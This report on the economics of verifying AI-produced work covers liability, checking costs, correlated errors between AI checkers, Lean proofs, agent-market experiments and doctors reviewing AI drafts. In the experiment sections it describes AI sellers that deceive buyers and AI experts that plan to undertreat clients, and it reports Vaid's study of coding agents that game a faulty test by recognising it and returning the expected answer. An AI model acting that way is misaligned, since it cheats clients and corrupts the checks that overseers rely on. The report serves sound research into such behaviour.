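An expert who charges a flat fee and is liable for solving the client's problem will choose the cheapest service that solves it. Without liability, a flat fee rewards undertreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer apply this to American health maintenance organizations, which charge a fixed price per member. Patients complained that these organizations provided cheap treatment when they needed expensive treatment, and the organizations had sought, and sometimes received, relief from liability. The economists acknowledge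 that the complaints may partly reflect the organizations' reluctance to overtreat. But a firm that charges a flat fee for AI-drafted work and disclaims responsibility for errors has the same two incentives to do too little.

### Experts who do not recognize a hard case

Experts in the game diagnose every problem perfectly and at no cost, but real experts may not know that a case is hard, particularly if they rely on AI to assess it. A lawyer who asks an AI system for the relevant precedents and gets a confident, orderly answer may honestly but wrongly conclude that the law is settled. The client is then as badly served as if the lawyer had cheated.

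Equal margins do not prevent such errors, because they only make experts willing to act on what they know. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) reach this conclusion in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, using a model where diagnosis takes effort. When margins are close enough, experts recommend the service they believe the client needs, but they put enough effort into diagnosis only under a well-designed liability rule.

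Suppose that an expert in the game must spend 0.5 to find out which kind of problem a client has. At prices of 3 and 7, an expert earns 1 by guessing and 0.5 by diagnosing the problem first, so no expert diagnoses. Now suppose that experts must pay the client 10 for every problem they leave unsolved. Supplying the cheap service to everyone then costs 7 per client on average, including damages, and supplying the thorough one to everyone costs 6. Diagnosing first and then choosing the service costs 4.5, so liable experts diagnose.

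That holds only if clients discover the failures and can prove who caused them. If they manage this less than half the time, expected damages are so low that the expert's cheapest policy is to supply the cheap service to everyone without checking first. Damages that only compensate the client deter much less than the loss of 10,000 in the payment-page example, so clients would have to discover failures far more often for such damages to work.

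The possibility of honest error can also weaken liability. Xu and colleagues point out that when everyone knows diagnosis is imperfect, an expert can blame a failure on an honest mistake. An expert who used AI can plausibly blame the AI as well.

### Failures that nobody discovers or can trace

An undertreated client in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model at least learns that she still has a problem. Much AI-produced work lacks this feedback. The patient with the incomplete note does not know that her case is hard and may never learn that anyone mishandled it, in which case she cannot hold them liable.

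Even when a client discovers a failure, it may be hard to trace to the expert's work. A repaired machine can run for months and then break for reasons unrelated to the repair, and an owner with a long guarantee has less reason to look after it. If an intruder breaks into a hotel's booking system two years after delivery, the developer can blame the hotel for not installing updates. In medicine, some treatments fail however good the doctor is, and a court cannot easily measure pain. Erlei and Meub (2026) note in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* that it is often impossible to prove an expert's fraud or negligence.

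The expert may also be unable to pay a penalty. *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good under Limited Liability* (Bester and Ouyang, 2017) shows that if the client cannot penalize the expert, even the best possible contract leaves some undertreatment. A client who hires a freelance developer without savings or insurance is in roughly that position.

One alternative is to have one person diagnose the problem and another supply the service. In Bester and Dahm's model (*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, 2014), contracts with two separate agents can always achieve the efficient result. Bester and Ouyang also find that clients gain from the separation, though undertreatment may rise or fall depending on how accurate the expert's information is. A law firm could let someone other than the drafter decide how much checking each brief needs, but that person would still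 need to be able to recognize a hard case.

### Why shopping around can backfire

Xu and colleagues examine whether clients need either rule when they can go elsewhere. In their model, prices are fixed, and some experts are always honest while the rest are opportunists. A client can reject a recommendation and search for another expert. If a cheap service fails, she can return to the first expert or find a new one.

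In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, the cheap service costs the client 2, the thorough one costs 5, finding a new expert takes effort worth 1, and returning to the old one takes none. A client whose cheap repair fails realizes that her problem is big and that the expert misled her. She still returns to him because any expert will now charge her 5 for the thorough service, and finding a new one would take extra effort. She pays 7 in total, while an honest expert would have charged her 5. The researchers call the cheap service a "hook".

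This trick is less common when clients can search more easily. It is also less common when clients are unlikely ever to notice the failure, at least if big problems are common. A client who doesn't notice won't come back to buy the thorough service, which is more profitable under the model's assumptions. That restraint may not apply to AI work, because at a flat fee the unchecked version is more profitable, and the expert loses nothing if the client never returns.

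The possibility of a second opinion can also cause undertreatment. Xu and colleagues tested this by having the expert deduct the first fee from the price of the second service, so that a failed repair brings in no extra revenue. Opportunistic experts still undertreated when small problems and honest experts were common and the gap between the two prices was wide. In such a market, a client told she needs the expensive service suspects overtreatment and looks elsewhere, so the expert keeps her by recommending the cheap one. Hotels that have heard how cheap AI has made programming may react the same way to a developer who recommends a full security review. Their suspicion is reasonable if most pages are simple, but it penalizes a developer who correctly spots a hard case.

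Under liability, second opinions can instead usefully sort clients by the size of their problems. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe markets in which some experts handle only small problems at a low price and send everyone else to a full-service competitor, as backyard garages do with difficult repairs. With the game's numbers, this can happen if a second diagnosis costs less than 2. A cheap AI-based legal service could do the same if it recognized the cases it could not handle and had to pay for the ones it missed.

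## Theory: when checking AI work costs more than it seems worth

The experts in the last section cut corners because someone else bore the loss. An expert who bears every loss herself will still skip some checks, because checking takes time. A check pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 3% of a clinic's notes, each error does 500 of harm on average, and a doctor who reviews the draft catches 60% of errors. Each review prevents an expected 0.03 × 0.6 × 500 = 9 of harm and takes time worth 6, so the clinic has its doctors review every note. The errors they miss still do an expected 6 of harm per note.

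The vendor then halves the error rate to 1.5%. A review is now worth only 4.5, so the clinic stops reviewing the notes. Nobody catches the remaining errors, and expected harm rises to 7.5 per note even though the tool has improved.

| Error rate | Value of a review | Does the clinic review? | Expected harm | Harm plus reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | Yes | 6 | 12 |
| 2.1% | 6.3 | Yes | 4.2 | 10.2 |
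| 1.9% | 5.7 | No | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | No | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 3 | No | 5 | 5 |

The change hurts patients but produces a net gain for patients and the clinic combined, because harm plus reviewing falls from 12 to 7.5. The clinic could compensate patients for the extra 1.5 of harm out of the 6 it saves, but nothing in the example requires it to. Harm more than doubles as the error rate drops past the break-even point of 2%, and patients don't regain their original level of safety until the rate falls to 1.2%.

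The overall gain depends on the clinic counting all of the harm. If it bears only half, because patients never trace the rest to the note, a review is worth 4.5 to the clinic even at a 3% error rate. That is less than a review costs, so doctors never do one. Expected harm is then 15, which is 3 more than the total cost of harm and reviewing would be if doctors did review.

Spreading the harm among many readers has the same effect. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures a scientific argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten clinicians rely on a note and each bears a tenth of the harm, a review at the 3% rate is worth 0.9 to each of them. So none of them will spend 6 on it, even though one shared review would be worth 9 to the group.

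### Checking less instead of not at all

The clinic's doctors either review a note or don't, but in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reviewers choose how long to look. A reviewer who looks for *V* minutes catches a share 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*) of errors, where *k* is the average time needed to find one. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, fixing an error on the spot takes 10, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average whenever the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

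If the tool makes errors in 10% of drafts, the best policy is to check each draft for about 12 minutes. The best checking time falls to about 6 minutes at a 3% error rate and to less than one minute at 1%. In all three cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error, because the reduction in checking offsets the tool's improvement. The finished work gets better only when the tool's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. Harm never rises as the tool improves, so the jump in harm in the clinic's example comes entirely from the all-or-nothing choice about checking.

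Real checking probably lies between the two. A doctor who has to open a recording and find the right passage before comparing anything faces a nearly all-or-nothing choice. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. The reviewer too switched between checking and not checking near the break-even point, though this is not direct evidence about people.

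*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives another reason why people may switch abruptly. It models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. Small differences in how well she spots errors can change which option she chooses. The case is simple if she cannot spot AI errors at all. With the paper's default numbers, she succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to her and 26 more to her employer.

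Suppose doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1 to her. Using the AI would save that effort but lose her 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so she works by hand. If a better AI succeeds 70% of the time, she loses only 0.7 by using it, so she switches. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1.3, less a small saving on her effort. The more capable AI has lowered the quality of the work, even though she judged her own interests correctly. In the same model, workers check more when they are rewarded for checks that the employer can observe.

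All of this assumes that workers know how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times as reliable as it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious wastes only about 7 minutes. Finding out the true error rate also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that errors occur in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, someone has to audit 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them. That audit can become out of date when the vendor updates its model.

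### When production gets cheaper faster than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), by the business-school researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, applies the checking problem to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes as AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it follows a different formula:

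cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ checkers' experience

Firms automate a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify the work when checking costs less than their budget for it, which depends on what they have at stake. These two conditions give four kinds of task, which this report illustrates with its own examples.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
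|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": copying totals from invoices | "Runaway risk zone": searching for every relevant precedent |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Artisan zone": repairing a leaking pipe | "Pure tacit zone": settling a feud between business partners |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. As computing power grows without limit, the first share approaches 100%, while people's time and experience constrain the second. The gap can understate how many tasks AI can do without anyone being able to afford to verify them. For example, if AI can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 60%, the gap is zero, but if only 40% of tasks are in both groups, AI can do another 20% that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from this unverified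 share, but their equation for how AI drifts away from what people want uses the gap, so it would show no drift in this example.

Firms still use AI in the runaway risk zone because they keep the savings and pay for only part of the harm. In the model, a firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against its liability for unverified work. The budget shrinks toward the minimum as liability disappears. It also shrinks as the AI becomes better aligned with what people want, for the same reason that the clinic stopped reviewing notes.

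It is less clear whether firms generally check too little. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a small coordinated cut in verification can even make society better off if firms do not share a common risk of losses. If they do, more verification has benefits beyond the firm, but these may not outweigh its effect on wages. In that case, the model still supports shifting a little money from AI capacity to verification.

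The loss of junior training makes verification more expensive over time. Junior staff learn to recognize errors by doing routine work, and AI takes over that work first. In the model, experience grows with practice and declines at a constant rate, so in the long run it equals practice divided by the rate of decline. With practice of 0.5 a year and a decline rate of 10%, experience settles at 5. If the wage is 100 and the truth takes 2 years to come out, verification then costs 40. If practice falls to 0.3, experience settles at 3 and the cost rises to 67, so a firm with a budget of 60 stops verifying. Simulated cases could replace the lost practice, but firms or governments would have to pay for them.

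Catalini and colleagues describe two long-run outcomes. In the "hollow economy", measured output rises sharply while unverified work uses up resources and its failures accumulate. In the "augmented economy", investment in training, monitoring and liability lets verification keep pace.

The formulas do imply some of this. AI's reach grows with computing power, lost practice raises the cost of verification if wages stay the same, and greater liability leads firms to verify more. But the model assumes that human practice shrinks as AI improves. It also calculates a tipping point beyond which an extra AI agent uses up more than it produces, without proving that the economy must end up hollow or augmented. The researchers leave a full treatment of those dynamics to a later version. They do not calibrate the model to data, so it gives no estimate of how large the gap is or when a tipping point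 might come.

Two assumptions strongly affect the model's results. One extension lets wages vary, and experts' pay may rise faster with experience than their efficiency does. Taken literally, that version makes verification cheaper when experience is lost, which reverses the result about junior training. More importantly, the model counts AI work as useful output only if it has been verified. An unchecked payment page worth 400 to a hotel would count for nothing, so the hollow economy is partly a result of this assumption.

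### AI as the checker

Computing power can also make checking cheaper if a second AI system does it. Suppose an AI check of a medical note costs 0.10 and catches 60% of errors, the same share the doctors caught. The check is worth its cost whenever more than about 0.03% of notes contain an error. For the clinic that stopped reviewing at an error rate of 1.5%, it would cut expected harm per note from 7.5 to 3.

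If a second model catches 60% of errors in a test, it is likely to catch a smaller share in real drafts. The model that wrote the draft has already avoided most mistakes that such models can detect, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones that a similar model would also miss.

A buyer who uses one AI model to check another's work may miss errors that both models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Buying the checker from a different company may help little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors are about as correlated between AI judges from different providers as between those from the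 same provider. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, though one of the models was GPT-4o, which is now outdated.

Even a different type of model may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized scoring models and found that both were wrong in the same places. Some of that overlap may come from the human ratings used as the answer key, since the raters sometimes disagreed.

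Shared blind spots reduce the value of adding more checkers. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss only 16%. But suppose no model can detect 30% of the errors, and each checker misses one in seven of the rest. Each still misses 40%, but both miss about 31%, and a third checker barely lowers that.

The clinic may then drop a human review that is worth more than it costs. Suppose each error does 4,000 of harm, the tool's error rate is 1.5%, and a doctor would still catch 60% of whatever the two AI checkers missed. If the clinic wrongly believes that the checkers' errors are independent, it values the doctor's review at 5.8, just below its cost of 6, when the review is actually worth about 11. In Murray's article, Catalini warns of this kind of false confidence.

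Some blind spots arise because the checker lacks the source material, and those are easier to fix. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer only after it received the three source passages. Checking a note likewise requires the recording or transcript. Having the transcript is not always enough, since the judges Fox and colleagues tested had it and still missed most omissions.

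Even a poor AI check can be worth running because it costs so little. If 1.5% of pieces of work contain an error and each error causes 500 of harm, a check that catches only 5% of errors prevents an average of 0.375 of harm per piece, nearly four times its cost of 0.10. The risk is in treating agreement among several models as a substitute for a different kind of check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

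Mathematics now has an extreme example of AI work that is quick to check. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. One independently written checking program finished in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

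The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check and provides the scripts, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat it rather than trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. The check catches practically every invalid step and takes only some computer time, so under the checking rule it is worth running however reliable the author is.

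People did not need to understand the proof first, either. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft written with AI help, still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

Readers have to trust that the Lean code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it does not exclude zero. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared mathematical library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

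The checking program could also be wrong. Lean's creator notes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it, and links to reports on two sets of bugs from August 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians therefore run several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). This works better than adding AI judges because programmers wrote some of the checkers separately and in different languages. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, so even AI-written software can be trusted with little checking when someone has stated exactly what it must do.

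Unlike a Lean proof, a legal brief or medical note has no formal statement to meet. Nobody can list in advance everything a complete medical note must contain, because that depends on what the patient says. Lean has fixed rules for what counts as a valid step, whereas two good lawyers may disagree about whether a precedent supports an argument. A Lean proof also comes with everything a computer needs to check it, but the evidence for a medical note is a conversation, which is lost unless someone recorded it. These differences matter most for omissions. Lean's checker rejects a proof that is missing a necessary step, but a reader can't tell from a medical note alone that it leaves out the patient's breathlessness.

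Parts of such documents can still be easy to check. A computer can look up whether every case cited in a brief exists, and *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, advises buyers to ask vendors whether citations can be traced. It argues that a tool can pay for itself even if people review all its output, as long as checking the output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies fields from documents. Where checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision, full review uses up the savings. A recording makes part of a medical note easier to check, because software can compare each statement with what the patient said, but a clinician still has to judge whether anything important is missing.

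## Experiments with artificial markets

In a real market, nobody knows the true quality of every piece of work, so it is hard to tell whether lemons are displacing careful work. Researchers can avoid this problem by building small markets in which they control quality. They pay volunteers or use AI systems to act as buyers and sellers, then change one thing at a time, such as what buyers can see or whether sellers are liable.

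### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* tested how well people cope when some of the AI systems on offer are lemons. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

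Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% on average. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the payoff calculations use it as their accuracy.) Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was low for two-thirds of the lemons but as high for the rest as for the good systems. A last group of 30, which faced nine lemons, also saw a data-quality score that identified the one good system. The other six groups had 50 members each.

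The researchers assumed that people would be right 55% of the time on their own, earning 16.5 coins per decision. With six lemons, delegating to a random system earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than deciding alone. Someone who sees accuracy scores can rule out four of the lemons. Two-thirds of the remaining systems are good, so delegating to one of them at random earns 19.5 coins, 3 more than deciding alone.

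| Lemons out of ten | Predicted gain from delegating, names only | With accuracy scores | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.8 | not tested |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | not tested |
| 9 | −8.3 | −4.9 | 12 |

The paper's figures for three and nine lemons differ by up to 1.5 coins from what its stated accuracies imply, but the signs are the same.

Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted far too little. Outside the group that saw both scores, they delegated 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. Those who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds of feedback.

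Accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. Participants given scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions when there were three lemons, and 24 more when there were six. The scores almost entirely offset the increase from three lemons to six. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with high scores were lemons, and the gain was only 8 coins, which could have been chance.

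People who saw both scores could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. They still delegated only 57.7% of decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins out of the 810 they could have expected from always delegating. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or distrust of AI as reasons, but did not test them. Even a perfect label may not persuade buyers to use AI where it is better than they are.

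This experiment tested buyers' behavior. It did not test Akerlof's prediction that good sellers leave, because prices were fixed and no seller could enter, leave or change quality. The feedback also made the AI's answers an experience good, whose quality buyers can judge after using it. Buyers of legal briefs or medical notes often get no feedback, so they would probably learn even less. The lemons were also unusually bad, since a system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does far worse than a coin toss. Unchecked AI work is often right, which makes its failures harder to notice. Finally, participants could not check an answer before accepting it.

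### Sellers who can lie

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with AI systems as the twelve buyers and twelve sellers. A single deceptive AI ran some of the seller accounts, advertised poor cars as better ones, and replaced any account whose rating fell too low. It took less than 5% of revenue when it ran three accounts and 10–17% when it ran nine. With nine, buyers made about six bids per round instead of ten.

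Buyers avoided most of the lemons, but partly by buying fewer cars, which also reduces honest sellers' sales. They could have done better by consistently using seller ratings, which were nearly perfect for honest sellers and much lower for deceptive accounts. When the deceptive seller ran six accounts, instructing buyers to be sceptical cut its share of revenue by roughly 30%.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let AI sellers choose both the true and the advertised quality of their products. The sellers, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4o, misrepresented quality when ratings were the only safeguard. They did so less when the market also had warrants, which are deposits that sellers put behind their claims. A buyer who successfully challenges a claim receives the deposit minus a fee. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with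 AI sellers and human buyers had the same result.

Warrants, like liability, depend on the buyer finding out the true quality of what they bought. In both simulations, buyers learned this after every purchase, unlike the hotel, which doesn't know about its security hole.

### AI experts and their clients

Erlei studied clients who do not know what they need. The study used the game described earlier, in which an expert can supply a cheap service that does not solve big problems. The AI players ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their behavior is now mainly of historical interest.

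When AI systems played both clients and experts, the market collapsed unless experts were liable. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each of twelve combinations of rules and instructions. Without liability, no client approached an expert in any of 320 markets, although in theory competition should keep such markets open. With liability, every client approached an expert, and total income reached its maximum of 24, compared with the 6.4 that four clients together receive for staying away.

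The AI experts' prices were too high to attract clients who expected to be cheated, and those clients were often right. Experts given no goal usually planned to cheat, and those told to maximize their own income nearly always planned to. Experts told to maximize the combined income of expert and client mostly planned to supply the right service, but clients could not see that instruction, so they avoided these experts too.

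Human clients were more trusting, especially of other people. Erlei recruited about 300 people as experts and 300 as clients. With no rules, 66% of clients approached an expert, and about 70% of experts planned to treat every client honestly. Erlei then had about 600 other clients face AI experts instructed to maximize their own income. Only 44–50% of these clients approached an expert when there were no rules, and the AI experts always supplied the cheap service while charging for the thorough one.

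The table compares human experts with AI experts that had received only the rules of the game. The changes in income are totals for a market of four experts and four clients.

| Rule | Share of possible income, human experts | Share of possible income, AI experts | Change in clients' income with AI | Change in experts' income with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | −4.5 | +1.2 |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | −4.6 | +0.5 |
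| Liability | 84% | 84% | −3.3 | +6.6 |

Experts therefore had a reason to switch to AI even when it reduced total income. Liability prevented that reduction, but clients still lost money to experts because the AI charged 8, above the competitive price of 5. But another group of AI experts, which had received data from the markets between AI systems, charged only 6 under liability, and their clients earned 2.9 more than the clients of human experts.

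A third group of AI experts received 300 records of human clients' choices. Under verifiability, they charged 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the thorough one, which earned them 2 either way. In theory, equal margins keep experts honest. Human experts with equal margins often do choose to be honest, but these AI experts supplied the cheap service every time. Two-thirds of clients approached them, about the same share as approached human experts.

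### Experts who can delegate to AI

Erlei also let human experts decide whether to set prices and treat clients themselves or have the AI do it. A large majority delegated, and more did so when they could choose the AI's goal. Slightly more than half of those who chose a goal picked one that took the client's income into account.

Another 610 clients then chose among these experts, knowing which ones had delegated. With no other rules, 80% approached an expert when they could see the goals experts had chosen, compared with 66% when they could not. Disclosure reduced the share who picked a self-interested AI from 53% to 11%, and raised the share who picked one that maximized combined income from 20% to 58%. The market achieved 74% of its possible income with disclosure and 52% without it.

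When every AI was self-interested, telling clients the AI's goal reduced the share who approached an expert from 70% to 56%, which protected some clients from undertreatment. It also reduced experts' average earnings from 1.9 to 1.1. Experts who profit from a selfish AI are therefore unlikely to disclose its goal voluntarily.

Disclosure worked partly because it was always true. Erlei points out that in a real market every expert would have a reason to claim good intentions, so clients would learn nothing from the claim unless someone enforced honesty. Even from a true statement of the AI's goal, clients would learn little about honest mistakes, which the game ruled out by giving experts a perfect diagnosis.

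### A newer model and repeated dealings

In March 2026, Erlei and Meub published similar simulations with GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. In 600 one-round markets, every client again participated under liability. With no rules, AI clients approached only the experts that were maximizing combined income, and these experts charged so little that they lost money. Under verifiability, all GPT-5.1 clients approached experts with no stated goal, which planned to undertreat them, whereas Claude 3.5 clients had avoided such experts entirely.

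Real clients often return to the same expert, so Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds. Prices fell, and nearly all clients of self-interested experts were trading by the fourth round. The experts still planned to undertreat almost every client with a big problem. When clients could recognize individual experts, a market's four clients earned a total of 55, but would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. The clients could see their losses after each round but kept buying because prices were low.

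Recognition helped in other markets. When experts had no stated goal, it raised clients' total income from 103 to 184. So reputation had no consistent effect, which matters if people start letting AI agents choose professionals for them.

Erlei and Meub compared these markets with the human markets that Dulleck and colleagues had studied in the laboratory. Without rules or recognition, human experts undertreated 73% of clients with big problems, while AI experts with no stated goal planned to undertreat nearly all of them. The AI market still achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 13% for the human one, because prices were lower and clients traded more often. Clients can be better off with poor service at a low price than with slightly better service at a high price. Verifiability raised the gains to 34% in the human market but reduced them to 9% in the AI market.

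### How cheating spreads among AI agents

The self-interested experts in these games cheated because their instructions rewarded it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI coding agents that cheated even though their instructions forbade it. Vaid's experiments had no prices or buyers, so they are evidence about suppliers of AI work and not about markets.

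Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent wrote code that passed anyway, for example by recognizing the test and returning the expected answer.

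Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, and telling agents about this rule was enough to encourage cheating. Of 68 lone agents that knew the rule, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not know it and had no earlier work to copy.

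Catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Early warnings worked better: after an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had accepted the cheat yet, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

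Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. The choice of model can matter a lot to a software client, who usually cannot see which model the developer used.

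Vaid's results suggest that a firm could deliver lemons without anyone there deciding to cut corners, if its agents learn from one another what passes inspection. How often this happens is unknown. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest work could never pass the faulty test, whereas it can pass in most programming jobs.

### From artificial markets to real ones

Artificial markets are good for comparing rules because researchers can hold everything else constant and count cases of undertreatment that a real client would never discover. The percentages do not carry over to law firms or clinics because they depend on numbers the researchers chose, such as the even split between big and small problems or the accuracy of the lemons.

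Liability did well in every version of the experts' game, partly because the rules removed the expert's option to leave a problem unsolved. The game therefore shows what perfect liability would achieve, which is more than any court can achieve when clients miss failures or cannot trace them.

Anonymous players also have no licence to lose and no colleagues to face, which may make them less honest than real professionals. But they know researchers will see what they do, which may make them more honest. AI players are a poor substitute for either group. With no rules, two-thirds of human clients approached human experts, while Claude 3.5 clients never approached AI experts. Simulations with AI players are more informative about markets where AI agents do the buying and selling.

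None of these experiments tests the central prediction that unchecked AI work drives out careful work. A test would need human sellers who can choose between the two, prices that can change, and buyers who never find out how good some of their purchases were. Measuring the effect on safety would also require people outside the deal who bear part of the harm.

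## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the errors

An AI draft becomes careful work only if someone reviews it and finds the errors. Researchers can test a review by counting how many of the draft's known errors the reviewer corrected. They know the errors either because they planted them or because someone else looked for them independently.

### What doctors corrected in discharge papers

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Doctors prepared one group's discharge papers from the usual template, while a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's papers for doctors to review. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

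The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Medical shorthand is often ambiguous ("MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis), and a wrong expansion looks as professional as a correct one. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice an invented symptom, but may skim past a familiar-looking term.

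Because these numbers are small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations, assuming the errors are independent. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference in detection rates is probably real, at least in this department.

Doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors overall, or 55%, close to the 60% assumed for the clinic in the earlier example. An average like this can mislead a clinic deciding whether reviews are worth their cost. In the earlier example, 3% of notes contained an error, each error did 500 of harm and a review cost 6. If all the errors were unsupported additions, a review would prevent about 12 of harm. If they were all wrong abbreviations, it would prevent about 4, which is less than the review costs.

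The researchers found no discrepancy they rated as seriously consequential in either group's final records, and families understood the two kinds of papers about equally well. But the trial was too small to rule out rare serious errors. Even if one in 50 AI-assisted records contained such an error, a sample of 58 would include none about 31% of the time.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations remained. A hospital that tracked only whether doctors edited the drafts would have concluded that the doctors were reviewing them closely.

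### Less editing, more inaccuracies

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, edit AI drafts with how they edit other doctors' writing. Each text was the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a hospital stay. For each of 100 patients, the study used one version that the patient's own doctors had written and one that AI had drafted. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited both without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text.

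The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, with two judging each pair. In 129 of the 200 comparisons, they rated the texts equally free of made-up or wrong content. They preferred the doctors' version in 52 comparisons, in most cases slightly, and the AI version in 19.

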